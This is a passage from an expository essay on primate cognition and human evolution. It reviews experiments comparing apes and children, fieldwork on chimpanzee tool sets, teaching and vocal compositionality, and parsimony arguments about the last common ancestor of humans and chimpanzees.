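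Four parrot species scored no better than chance on any of the groups of tasks, although other experiments have found remarkable abilities in parrots. Pika and colleagues suspect that the birds' relationships with their testers affected the scores. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand. The parrots worked with ten familiar people who had not raised them and four assistants they did not know.

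### Why an ape might fail

Upbringing can change an ape's test score, as it can a bird's. Christophe Boesch, who spent decades studying wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, raised this objection to comparing captive apes with children from ordinary homes. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins developed it for tests of pointing. By the time a child is tested, adults have spent years pointing things out to her, and her parent often sits nearby during the test. The ape sits behind mesh or plastic and watches a member of another species. When the child does better, the cause could be her species, her upbringing or the way the test was run.

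Apes with unusual upbringings help to separate these explanations. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, reviews tests in which a person hides food in one of two boxes and points to the right one. Captive chimpanzees usually do badly, but chimpanzees and bonobos that grew up in human surroundings understand the pointing. The captive chimpanzees must therefore fail for some reason other than a limit of their species. Moore thinks they weren't paying attention to the right thing. In one eye-tracking experiment, a person tried to draw a chimpanzee's attention to one of two identical objects. The chimpanzees looked longer at both objects, rather than only the one indicated, as if they knew there was something to find and preferred to find it themselves.

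Moore also discusses Christian Kliesch's theory of where this difference comes from. Young chimpanzees can move around on their own at three to five months, but human babies need eight to twelve. A baby who is curious about the world but can't reach it has to watch the faces and hands of people who can. If Kliesch is right, slow physical development could have made humans attentive to one another without a new ability to understand minds. Slower development is a fairly ordinary biological change, and it would be hard to tell from adult behaviour alone that it had been a decisive step.

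Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their apes lived in large social groups in semi-natural surroundings and had grown up in close contact with people. In a separate test of reactions to new people and objects, the apes were bolder than the children, and the bolder apes did no better at the social tasks. Earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes do better with another ape than with a human. Herrmann and colleagues accepted that experts would dispute the choice of social tasks more than the choice of physical ones, but they had chosen skills that children need to take part in a culture.

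These replies deal well with the worry that the apes were frightened or uninterested. They are less convincing about experience, because a relaxed ape may still have no reason to think a pointing finger is meant to help it. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks but better at social ones, which Herrmann and colleagues connect with dogs' history of living among humans. A readiness to use human signals can apparently evolve in an animal that builds nothing, so although it may have been important for our ancestors, it clearly wasn't sufficient by itself.

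Success in these experiments is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If an ape succeeds and the experimenter has ruled out hints and simpler tricks, at least some apes have an ability good enough for the task. An ape that fails may lack the ability, but it may also be bored, inexperienced or confused about what the tester wants. For this reason, the most informative results of recent years are successes at tasks that apes had failed before.

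### Beliefs and evidence

The standard test of whether a child understands beliefs uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look, and the right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Apes failed versions of this test for years, and many psychologists concluded that only humans understand false beliefs.

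Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, used a method from infant research that requires no answer. They showed films to 19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film, a man knows which of two boxes contains a stone. While he is away, someone in an ape costume moves the stone and then takes it away. After the man returned, but before he reached for anything, the apes tended to look at the box where he would wrongly expect to find the stone. They had seen the stone being taken away, so they weren't just looking at its location.

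A simpler explanation is that apes have learned a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last saw them", and know nothing about belief. Kano (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, tested this by adapting an experiment on 18-month-old infants. Some infants had worn a real blindfold and others had worn one that looked the same but was see-through. They then all watched the same scene with a blindfolded person. The version for apes used a barrier instead of a blindfold. Only apes that knew from experience that the barrier was opaque expected the person behind it to search in the wrong place. Both groups of apes saw the same behaviour, so a rule about behaviour would not explain the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what someone else could see.

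In the 2016 Science News article *Chimps, other apes take mind reading to humanlike level*, the psychologist Amanda Seed pointed out that nobody had yet shown that apes could act on this knowledge. The paper *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* soon provided some evidence that they could. Apes helped a person open a box and behaved differently depending on whether the person had a true or false belief about what was inside.

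The results count against a sharp divide between humans and other apes in understanding belief. They also weaken Tomasello's claim that humans came to understand belief by working together, since other apes seem to have at least a simple form of this understanding. But they don't undermine his central claim, because an ape that knows what someone else believes may still have no wish to share its own beliefs. Moore compares the apes' understanding to that of infants who can't yet talk, and still thinks that apes lack joint attention.

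Chimpanzees can also weigh evidence for their own beliefs. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about which of two boxes held food, let them choose, and then gave a clue in favour of the other box. Some clues were strong, such as a view of the food, and some were weak, such as a rattling sound. The chimpanzees mostly kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker and changed it when the new clue was stronger. In another experiment, the researchers undermined a clue after giving it, for instance by showing that a stone had caused the rattle. The chimpanzees took this into account, which they could not have done just by associating rattles with food. This is evidence against the view that apes reason only from what they can currently perceive, though choosing between two boxes requires much less than reasoning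 about hidden causes in general.

### Learning from a trained companion

The largest gap in Herrmann's battery of tests was in copying, where chimpanzees scored 10% and children 86%. This result is important for theories of cumulative culture, which predict that ape traditions never go beyond what one ape could invent.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this limit on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They left a puzzle box in two groups' enclosures for three months. To get a peanut, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull a drawer open and hold it there, drop the ball in, and push the drawer shut. No chimpanzee managed it. The researchers then trained one member of each group and put the box back for another three months. This time, 14 others learned the skill.

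Different conditions probably explain most of the contrast with the earlier score. Herrmann's apes had three chances to copy a human stranger, while the Zambian chimpanzees could watch a companion for months and try again whenever they liked. The result shows that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill that dozens of them had failed to invent in three months. It does not rule out that a chimpanzee would eventually have invented it. Humans had designed the solution and nobody improved it, so the skill did not build up over time.

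Chimpanzees also seem to copy less exactly than children do. Moore describes an experiment in which children, but not chimpanzees, copied how a difficult knot was tied. Chimpanzees that watch a tool user tend to learn what the tool does to the object and then work out their own way of gripping or hitting. Laland and Seed describe studies in which a person taps a box for no reason before raking out a reward. Children copy the useless tap, but chimpanzees leave it out. The chimpanzees' approach is more sensible when the learner can see how the tool works, but worse when the learner can't, as with a recipe that removes poison from a plant by steps nobody understands.

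Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment with a three-stage puzzle box. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only children aged three and four learned the longer and more complex third stage. This pattern is more consistent with apes having a limited ability to copy than with their having none. If so, transmission fidelity in apes is low but not zero, and a modest rise could have had a large effect on what a group kept.

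### Pretend juice and possible futures

Suddendorf and Corballis proposed that only humans can assemble imaginary scenes. Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye ran one of the most direct tests of this claim, described in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo* (2026). Kanzi had learned to communicate with people by pointing at symbols, and he understood a good deal of spoken English. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to tip one cup back into the jug, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that was still supposed to contain juice in 34 of 50 trials. Guessing would produce a score at least that high less than 1% of the time.

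To check whether Kanzi believed the pretend juice was real, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. He chose the real one in 14 of 18 trials. A third experiment, with pretend grapes, gave nearly the same score as the first. Kanzi could apparently keep track of something he knew was not there. These results don't show that ordinary bonobos pretend, because Kanzi was a single ape with a lifetime of training, and he was wrong about a third of the time. He also followed a scene that a person had invented, which is less demanding than inventing one.

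Planning for more than one possible future is a harder test. Laland and Seed describe an experiment in which a reward drops from one of two exits and the participant can't tell which. From the age of three or four, children held a hand under each exit, but apes did not. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees with two pieces of food on unsteady platforms and a rock that might fall on either. The chimpanzees held both platforms steady more often when they couldn't tell where the rock would land than when they could. As with pointing, the apes' apparent lack of ability depended partly on the task.

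### Remembering order

Apes have eventually shown some success at most of the tasks. Memory for order is the most likely exception. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind had based their theory on experiments with birds and other mammals, but nobody had designed a test of the theory for great apes.

In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos, including Kanzi. A touchscreen showed one colour for a second and then, after a short gap, showed the same colour or a different one. If the target sequence was blue followed by yellow, the bonobo had to press the left button after seeing it and the right button after yellow–blue, blue–blue or yellow–yellow. Half the trials used the target sequence, so an animal that always pressed the same button would be right 50% of the time.

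After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were still at about that level. In the final 120 trials, their average scores on the four sequences ranged from 46% to 52%. Five university students reached about 79% after an average of 22 trials.

Kanzi's score of 61% to 63% on every sequence over the whole experiment is not clear evidence of partial learning, because the program repeated a sequence after each mistake and counted the repeats towards the score. An animal that guessed first and switched sides after every mistake would score about 67% without remembering any order. The other bonobos mostly scored below 50%, which is what repeating the same mistake would produce.

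The bonobos had trouble remembering even one colour for a few seconds. When they had to match a coloured square to one they had just seen, Kanzi was right 85% of the time with no delay, 71% after two seconds, and 55% after ten, which is close to guessing. A nine-year-old bonobo called Teco scored almost the same. Humans can do this kind of task without errors after two days. The bonobos' difficulty with order may therefore come from a more general weakness in memory for arbitrary things.

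Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, argue that the test was unfair in another way. The link between blue followed by yellow and the left button is arbitrary. Humans know from experience that order often matters in puzzles, while a bonobo first has to discover that the two colours belong together. The researchers designed a task in which order has a visible effect. An experimenter drops a ball of paper and some food into a tube, one after the other. If the paper goes in first, it blocks the tube and the food stays within reach. If the food goes in first, it falls through into a box and is lost. The participant then chooses between the tube and a smaller but certain reward.

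No monkey reached the main test. Three chimpanzees completed the planned 300 trials without passing, but one of them, Masindi, passed after 324. In a second version, the same order predicted the reward, but the tube did not affect it. Two chimpanzees started this version and neither finished it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the first, causal version helped them.

The human results are clearer. Children aged three to eleven got 78% right in the causal version, where the cause was visible, and 52% in the arbitrary one. Adults got 81% and 69%. In the arbitrary version, ten-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds, and only eleven-year-olds did as well as they did in the causal version.

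Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence*, reply that every monkey and all but one chimpanzee still failed an improved task, while humans learned much faster. They add that an animal could pass with fading memory traces alone, because the more recent event leaves a stronger trace. Counting trials doesn't reveal whether Masindi relied on traces or stored the order. They suggest comparing how hard animals find it to tell different pairs of sequences apart. An animal that relies on traces should find it easiest to tell AB from A, harder to tell AB from BA, and hardest to tell AB from B. One that stores order should find all three about equally easy.

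Lind and colleagues are right that one slow success hardly closes the gap between apes and humans. But the children's scores are a serious problem for the original kind of test. A nine-year-old who can tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" can remember order, so if she scores near 50% with an arbitrary sequence, failing such a test doesn't show that someone lacks the ability. The children had only 12 trials, though, while the bonobos had thousands. The test may measure both how quickly someone realises that order matters and how well they remember it.

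Later studies don't settle the matter. Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, taught Kanzi and two rhesus macaques to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. They then replaced one shape with an ambiguous blend. People who see a blend in the rounded position tend to call it rounded afterwards, much as they use word order to decide whether *book* is a noun or a verb. The order made no difference to Kanzi or the macaques. Three other bonobos didn't complete the early training, and Kanzi took 137 sessions to learn the basic order, so this is another failure at a task that apes find very hard to understand.

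*The Lifetime of Sequential Memory Traces in the Absence of Language* found that a nonhuman primate species could learn a repeated sequence even when many random sequences came between the repetitions. Its memory of the sequence lasted much longer than researchers had assumed. Animals can evidently keep some information about order, though it remains possible that only humans can store a new and arbitrary order quickly and exactly.

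### When a difference in memory looks like a difference in reasoning

An ape may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, even when it is well motivated and the task is fair. Cantlon and Piantadosi think this problem affects the evidence for nearly every proposed decisive step, because almost all the tests require memory.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an animal can learn the pattern ABAB and recognise it in new material, such as CDCD. The rule is that the third item repeats the first and the fourth repeats the second. An animal that can hold four items in memory has all the information it needs to discover this rule. An animal that holds only the last three has lost the first item by the time the fourth arrives. It can still notice that the fourth repeats the second, so it can reject CDDC, but it can't tell CDCD from EDCD, because their last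 three items are the same. On a test made up of such pairs, it would score 50% however well it reasoned, and remembering one more item could raise its score to 100%.

An animal that knew the rule could check each part as the items arrived, which would take less memory, but it would first have to discover the rule. Tests of analogy, such as the one with the doghouse and the birdhouse, have the same problem. An ape might fail because it can't compare relations, or only because it can't hold all four things in mind at once.

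A modest difference in reliability can also make one species appear to lack an ability that another has. If one species remembers each item correctly 95% of the time and another 75% of the time, and errors on different items are independent, the first will remember all of four items about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and the second about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A researcher who counts 70% correct as a pass on the four-item task would conclude that only the first species has the ability.

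Apes and humans differ on simple tests of learning and memory. In a task where the subject has to pick the odd one out of three objects, chimpanzees needed an average of 2,208 trials to reach 90% correct, and children aged three to five needed 203. In a game where players turn over cards to find pairs, chimpanzees struggle to keep track of even four cards, while people can manage twelve. Neither task requires language, cooperation or an understanding of other minds.

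If memory is the obstacle, reducing the demand on it should help. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could solve analogies that other chimpanzees failed, presumably because a token let them compare two symbols instead of four objects. Macaques usually treat a list of symbols as a simple order, but with extra training they learned to treat it as a nested structure, as humans do spontaneously. Children with better working memory were more likely to use the nested structure. These results are hard to reconcile with theories that only humans can handle relations or nesting. A supporter of Merge could reply that a short nested list isn't grammar, and that an animal with Merge wouldn't need the extra training.

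Memory doesn't explain all of the apes' failures, though. Many captive chimpanzees fail to choose the right one of two boxes while someone points at it, a task that requires almost no memory. Apes with more human upbringings succeed, and no one has suggested that living with people doubles their memory. The difference here seems to be in what the apes attend to. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that biases in attention matter less than capacity, because even apes in human homes never learn nearly as much as a child. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to measure memory, attention and upbringing in the same individuals, then compare apes and children who match on all three. Herrmann and colleagues included only one memory task, with three trials, and the children and chimpanzees both scored above 90%, so it was too easy to reveal a difference in capacity.

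## Tool use, teaching and calls in wild apes

Only fieldwork can show whether apes, left to themselves, build on one another's discoveries or combine their calls into new messages, because studies in captivity test what apes can do with problems that people have designed. Researchers have recently reported simple forms of both abilities, known as cumulative culture and combinatorial language, in wild chimpanzees and bonobos. People often describe these abilities as uniquely human.

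### Tool sets and migrating females

Chimpanzees in the Congo region use two tools to fish for termites. They dig a tunnel to the underground nest with a strong stick, then pull a long plant stem through their teeth until its tip frays into a brush. They thread the stem down the tunnel, pull it out and nibble off the termites that have bitten it. The University of Zurich describes the technique in *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. It looks like an improvement on fishing with a plain stem, but sticks and stems rot, so no earlier versions survive.

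In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues used genes in place of the missing record. Young female chimpanzees usually leave the group they were born in, taking their genes and perhaps their skills with them. The researchers traced these moves with genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*. Stretches of DNA from a shared ancestor break into shorter pieces over the generations, so their length shows how long ago two groups exchanged migrants. The researchers used this method to trace migration back 5,000 years, and used rare genetic variants to trace it back 15,000.

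The researchers then compared the genetic links with the distribution of 15 foraging behaviours. Some of these need no tool, some need one (such as a leaf used as a sponge), and some need a set of tools. The researchers found no connection between migration and the simplest behaviours, but a clear one between migration and tool sets. We would expect this if chimpanzees rarely invent a tool set and usually get it from another group. Sites with a tool set also tended to have genetic links to sites with only its components. The researchers infer that chimpanzees built the sets by adding to or modifying simpler techniques.

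The evidence is better for the spread of tool sets than for their gradual improvement. Migrants carry genes as well as habits, so an inherited tendency could in principle produce the same pattern, but it would have to affect tool sets much more than simple behaviours. The link between sets and components is harder to interpret, because a group that has only one part of a set may have forgotten the rest. Any improvements were also few, since going from one tool to two or three takes only one or two additions. Having many separate traditions doesn't count as cumulative culture, according to *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites*. Gunasekaram and colleagues claim only "a few instances" of it in chimpanzees.

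### Reinvention and open-endedness

The primatologist Claudio Tennie thinks that apes could reinvent most of their behaviours individually. On his account, a young chimpanzee at a termite mound sees food and finds sticks lying about, so it is likely to discover termite fishing for itself. The tradition lasts in the group without any ape copying the technique. Differences between groups therefore don't prove that apes copy one another, since some groups may give their young more opportunities to discover a behaviour.

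Gunasekaram's results partly support Tennie. Simple behaviours had no connection with migration, as expected if apes easily reinvent them. Tool sets are harder to explain on his view, and so is the fact that captive chimpanzees in Zambia learned from a trained companion what none of them had invented in three months. He can still reply that a chimpanzee might invent a tool set given more time, which is hard to refute because no experiment can run indefinitely. Tennie seems right about much of what apes do and probably wrong about the most complex behaviours.

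The anthropologist Thomas Morgan is more willing to accept that apes have cumulative culture. He told Scientific American that the study was "the best evidence yet that wild chimp traditions really are cultural" and that they have evolved cumulatively. But he and the biologist Marcus Feldman argue that human culture is still distinctive because it is open-ended. It has kept producing new and more complex things with no apparent limit, whereas other animals' traditions may build up for a while and then stop.

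The use of medicinal plants gives some idea of the present difference between humans and other apes. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* cites a study in which BaYaka foragers in central Africa used 32 medicinal plants, though no one person knew all of them. Researchers have seen gorillas use nine of these plants and chimpanzees six.

Such counts measure how much a culture holds, though, while open-endedness concerns whether it can keep growing. People have watched wild chimpanzees for only a few decades, which is too short a time to distinguish a tradition that grows very slowly from one that has stopped. Early *Homo* would probably have failed a test of open-endedness too, since its stone tools changed little for hundreds of thousands of years. Open-endedness is a good description of what needs explaining, but it doesn't identify what changed.

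Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest that the change was social. In their account, members of the genus *Homo* began to move between groups more often and came to depend irreversibly on exchanging and building on ideas. Andrea Migliano, a senior member of the team, thinks that strict hierarchies, limited migration and the lack of spoken language hold chimpanzees back. If migration was the main obstacle, a small change in behaviour could have had a very large effect even if individuals could think no better than before. But the genetic study shows only that tool sets follow migration among chimpanzees, not that more migration would have kept their culture growing.

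### Whether chimpanzees teach

Young chimpanzees learn a lot by staring at others from close up, which researchers call peering. Isabelle Clark and colleagues observed more than 1,600 instances over nine years at Ngogo in Uganda (Yarbrough, 2026, *Adolescent Chimpanzees Learn to Feed and Groom by Watching Others*). Peering at feeding was most common around weaning. Peering at grooming had a second peak in mid-adolescence, and adolescent females did it more than males. Females usually join a new group at about that age, so they have reason to study local habits. This fits the idea that migrants spread skills, but the researchers recorded only what the chimpanzees watched, not what they learned.

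Biologists usually say that a skilled animal teaches when it acts in a learner's presence, is left worse off or at least gains nothing, and helps the learner to learn. The teacher doesn't have to intend any of this. *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees* (Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) applied this definition to termite fishing at Goualougo in the Republic of Congo. Chimpanzees that gave up a fishing probe used tools less and ate less afterwards, while those that received one did more of both.

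Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, looked for the same thing at Dindefelo in Senegal. Their camera traps recorded nearly 15 hours of chimpanzees fishing for algae and termites or dipping sticks into ant nests. Tools changed hands 33 times:

| How the tool changed hands | Transfers |
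|---|---|
| The first user abandoned it and another picked it up | 14 |
| Another took it without begging, and the first user allowed it | 13 |
| A piece broke off and another picked it up | 3 |
| Another took it by force | 2 |
| The first user offered it | 1 |

The researchers compared tool use for up to 30 seconds before and after each transfer, excluding abandoned tools. On average, the share of time spent using tools fell by at least 32 percentage points for first users and rose by at least 56 for recipients. Sánchez-Megías and colleagues conclude that these transfers are a type of teaching.

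The numbers come from at most 11 transfers, and they show less than the word "teaching" suggests. An animal without a tool will use tools less, and one that has just acquired a tool will use it more, even if it stole it. Nobody measured whether the recipients later became more skilful. Ten of the 33 recipients were adults, and four of the transfers went from offspring to mother. Most of the remaining evidence is of tolerance, which may well help the young to learn but takes little effort from the adult.

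The single offer is more impressive. A mother called Soukki left her stick in an ant nest, went after her daughter Saïsaï, aged three and a half to four, and brought her back to it. Saïsaï pulled the stick out and ate the ants while Soukki watched. In a second case, a juvenile slapped the rock beside an infant trying to crack a baobab fruit, moved the fruit up and down with the infant's hand still on it, and later cracked one open nearby. The researchers see this as possible encouragement and demonstration, but acknowledge that the juvenile may have wanted to steal the fruit.

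Chimpanzees also seem to help more where the skill is harder. *Teaching varies with task complexity in wild chimpanzees* (2020) compares Goualougo, where chimpanzees make brush-tipped probes, with Gombe in Tanzania, where termite fishing is simpler. Chimpanzees at Goualougo often moved to make it easier for another to take their tool, while those at Gombe never did and usually refused requests. The groups may differ for other reasons, such as general tolerance, but we would expect this pattern if chimpanzees adjust their help to what the young need.

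### Measuring what a pair of calls means

A communication system is compositional if the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, distinguishes two kinds. In what linguists call trivial compositionality, the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer. In nontrivial compositionality, one part changes the meaning of another, so a "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who also dances.

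Apes can't tell us what their calls mean, so researchers infer it from the circumstances. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, borrowed a method from the computational study of word meanings, which treats words as similar if people use them in similar contexts. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They noted up to 336 features of the situation for each of 735 calls and call pairs from 30 wild bonobos, such as what the caller was doing and what others did next.
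2. They turned these features into a map on which calls from similar situations lie close together.
3. They found the average position of each type of call and each pair.
4. They checked whether a pair's position matched what its two parts would predict.

Researchers concluded that every type of bonobo call occurs in at least one compositional pair and that three pairs are nontrivial. For example, they translate the high hoot as "pay attention to me" and the low hoot as "I am excited", but they interpret the two together as a call for attention from a bonobo in distress.

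Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, found a serious fault in Berthet and colleagues' statistics. They ran the analysis on 10,000 sets of random data, in which calls had no connection with circumstances. The method should have given a false positive about 5% of the time, but it did so 34.5% of the time, and 84.3% when the researchers kept the gaps in the original records. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls. In 26% of the shuffles, the types were at least as far apart as in the original data, so the original separation could easily have been due to chance.

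Tennie is one of the critics, and both he and Lind have theories that make humans look more distinctive, but their simulations don't depend on those theories. The reanalysis tests single calls and pairs together, so if it were evidence that bonobos lack compositionality, it would also be evidence that they don't use different calls in different situations, which is hard to believe. More likely, there were too few recordings, with only five for some pairs, and too many irrelevant features. The bonobo claim is currently unsupported, but nobody has refuted it.

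The chimpanzee evidence is somewhat stronger. In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025) used 4,323 recordings to test whether chimpanzees combine calls in several ways. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* gives one of their examples, a "ho" followed by a grunt. The situations in which chimpanzees use this pair resemble those for each of its two calls about equally, and those for any other call less. The researchers therefore think the pair combines the meanings of the two calls. Wartel and colleagues note that this team used fewer features and a different statistical method, which avoids some of the problems in the bonobo study.

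Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, still isn't convinced by either study. If one call modifies another, chimpanzees should use the pair in only some of the situations where they use the modified call. If the pair simply combines the two meanings, they should use it in situations where both calls would fit. For each pattern, Klinedinst finds only one chimpanzee pair that clearly follows it, and he finds no general rule that covers the bonobo pairs.

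Call combinations have two simpler explanations than grammar. First, a listener may hear two separate messages and infer the situation from them. Chimpanzees that meet a snake combine a call of surprise with one that recruits others, and a listener who hears "danger" and "come here" from the same place can understand the situation without grammar. Second, the apes may have memorised the pair as a single unit. To rule out memorisation, researchers need a combination that the listener has never heard, just as people who know *bad* and *mopper* understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it.

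A learned call would make such a test easier, and chimpanzees seem to have one. In November 2026 the Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls* reported that chimpanzees learn the meaning of their "raspberry" sound rather than inheriting it. If so, researchers could look for a group that has learned a new use for the sound and play it in an unfamiliar combination. But learning when to make a sound is much easier than learning thousands of new words, which also requires learning to make new sounds.

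### From pairs to unlimited grammar

Even if chimpanzees have compositional pairs, that is far from human grammar. An animal with v calls that strings together at most L of them can produce no more than v + v² + … + vᴸ different messages. With 12 calls and sequences of up to four, the limit is 22,620. Reaching that limit would require every sequence to have its own meaning, and *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review, says researchers have yet to show how far chimpanzee sequences differ in meaning.

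Human grammar has no such limit. Klinedinst gives the example of *great*, which turns *grandmother* into *great grandmother*, then that into *great great grandmother*, and so on. Each addition changes the meaning in the same predictable way. Someone who knew only the rule and two words would have this ability, which memorising even a million phrases would not provide.

The closest thing in apes to a phrase inside a larger phrase may be the way chimpanzees extend pairs of calls. *Chimpanzees produce diverse vocal sequences with ordered and recombinatorial properties* reports that chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast add a third call to pairs that they also use without it. The result could also be just a list of three calls. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that the pair keeps its own meaning and that the third call modifies the pair as a whole.

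Some monkeys use such sequences too. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* reports that sooty mangabeys use a twitter followed by a grunt in different situations from either call alone. Berthet says in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that nobody yet knows whether bonobos are special. If many monkeys combine calls, the ability may be very old, and it doesn't lead to language by itself.

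### The argument from precursors

Researchers often treat simple forms of human abilities in apes as evidence that humans developed gradually. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, Berthet's colleague Simon Townsend concludes that our ancestors already used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago. Even if he is right, his conclusion would only count against the claim that language arose from nothing. Supporters of a decisive step assume that the other ingredients were already there, so they should expect to find many of them in other apes. Finding those ingredients doesn't show whether the step occurred, just as finding wood and oxygen in Planer and Pain's example doesn't show whether anyone struck a match.

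Evolution usually modifies what already exists, so precursors are likely whether humans developed gradually or through a decisive step. If, for illustration, the chance of finding them were 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, finding them would raise the odds of gradual change by a factor of only about 1.2.

These findings matter more for particular theories. If chimpanzees did build up their tool sets over generations, humans are not the only species with cumulative culture. But this would be consistent with the theory that early humans crossed a threshold of copying accuracy, and would even give it some support, because a species just below the threshold should have a little cumulative culture that doesn't keep growing. The findings affect the theory of Merge less, because its supporters deny only that animals can keep building phrases out of phrases, not that they can put two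 calls together.

Intermediate cases would be better evidence against a decisive step. A population of apes whose tool sets kept gaining parts over the centuries, or an ape that could embed one phrase in another but go no further, would suggest a series of smaller steps. Field researchers have found neither. The gap between living apes and humans is therefore wide, but the hominins with intermediate abilities are extinct, so we can't determine from apes alone whether our ancestors crossed the gap in one step or many.

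## Inferring the last common ancestor

Nobody has found a fossil of the last common ancestor, so researchers have to infer what it was like before they can say what changed on the human line. Many use living chimpanzees as a guide, but Wilson (2021), in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, calls chimpanzees and bonobos our cousins, not our ancestors. The chimpanzee line has been evolving for as long as ours since the split, so a difference between humans and chimpanzees could have arisen on either line.

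### Gains, losses and outgroups

Suppose Tomasello is right that humans have shared intentionality and chimpanzees don't. The human line may have gained it after the split, or the common ancestor may have had it and the chimpanzee line lost it. Each history requires one change, so we can't tell which happened by comparing only these two species.

Biologists therefore look at an outgroup, a more distantly related species that helps them judge which of two relatives has changed. The gorilla line branched off before humans and chimpanzees separated, and the orangutan line branched off earlier still. Suppose gorillas and orangutans also lack shared intentionality, which would fit the orangutans' low scores on Herrmann's social tasks. The possible histories now need different numbers of changes:

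| History of shared intentionality | Changes |
|---|---|
| The human line gained it after the split from chimpanzees | 1 |
| An ancestor of humans and chimpanzees gained it after the gorilla line left, and the chimpanzee line lost it | 2 |
| The ancestor of all great apes had it, and the orangutan, gorilla and chimpanzee lines each lost it | 3 |

Biologists usually prefer the history with the fewest evolutionary changes, a rule called parsimony. Changes of this kind are rare, so a history that needs fewer of them is generally more likely. Here, the history with the fewest changes is the one in which humans gained shared intentionality after the split.

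The same method sometimes points to a change in chimpanzees. Female chimpanzees and bonobos have prominent sexual swellings, but women do not, and neither do female gorillas or orangutans. A single gain on the chimpanzee line explains this pattern, and Wilson reports that the biologists Duda and Zrzavý reached this conclusion. Someone who took the chimpanzee for the ancestor would instead conclude that women had lost the swellings. *Hand before foot?* raises a similar possibility about hands, because the hands of African and Asian monkeys are in many ways more like ours than ape hands are. If the ancestor also had such hands, the chimpanzee's long palm and fingers evolved later, and a theory of human evolution has less to explain.

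Moll (2016), in *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, points out that the last common ancestor could have had shared intentionality, or a simple form of it, and that competition then replaced it on the chimpanzee line. Moll claims only that nobody can rule this out, since evolution often removes useful traits, such as the legs of snakes.

Suppose the trait was as likely to appear just before the split as after it on the human line, and that each line then had a probability *l* of losing it. If the trait appeared before the split, chimpanzees must have lost it and humans must have kept it. That makes an early gain about *l*(1 − *l*) times as likely as a gain on the human line. Since *l*(1 − *l*) is never more than a quarter, the more parsimonious history, a gain on the human line, is at least four times as likely, even if the trait is easy to lose. But this calculation assumes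 that both lines were equally likely to lose the trait. If selection favored competition on the chimpanzee line and cooperation on the human line, the two histories could be almost equally likely.

### How bonobos and convergence upset the count

By the 1980s, field researchers had found that chimpanzees hunt, share meat, make tools and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Humans do all of these things and gorillas do not. The simplest explanation was that humans and chimpanzees had inherited these behaviours from their common ancestor, which the primatologist Richard Wrangham named *Pan prior*, "the early chimpanzee".

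Bonobos undermine this argument because they are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are but behave differently. They rarely use tools and hunt less often than chimpanzees. Members of different groups can spend days together, and when Wilson wrote, nobody had confirmed that a bonobo had killed another. Without bonobos, one gain before the split explains why both humans and chimpanzees kill their neighbours, while separate gains would take two changes. With bonobos included, the early gain must be followed by a loss on the bonobo line, so both histories take two changes and neither is more parsimonious.

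The count is also less reliable for behaviour that changes easily. Wilson notes that western chimpanzees live in more cohesive parties than eastern ones and tend to kill less often. He suggests that fairly small differences in ecology can have large social effects. If so, two changes in aggression over several million years would not be surprising.

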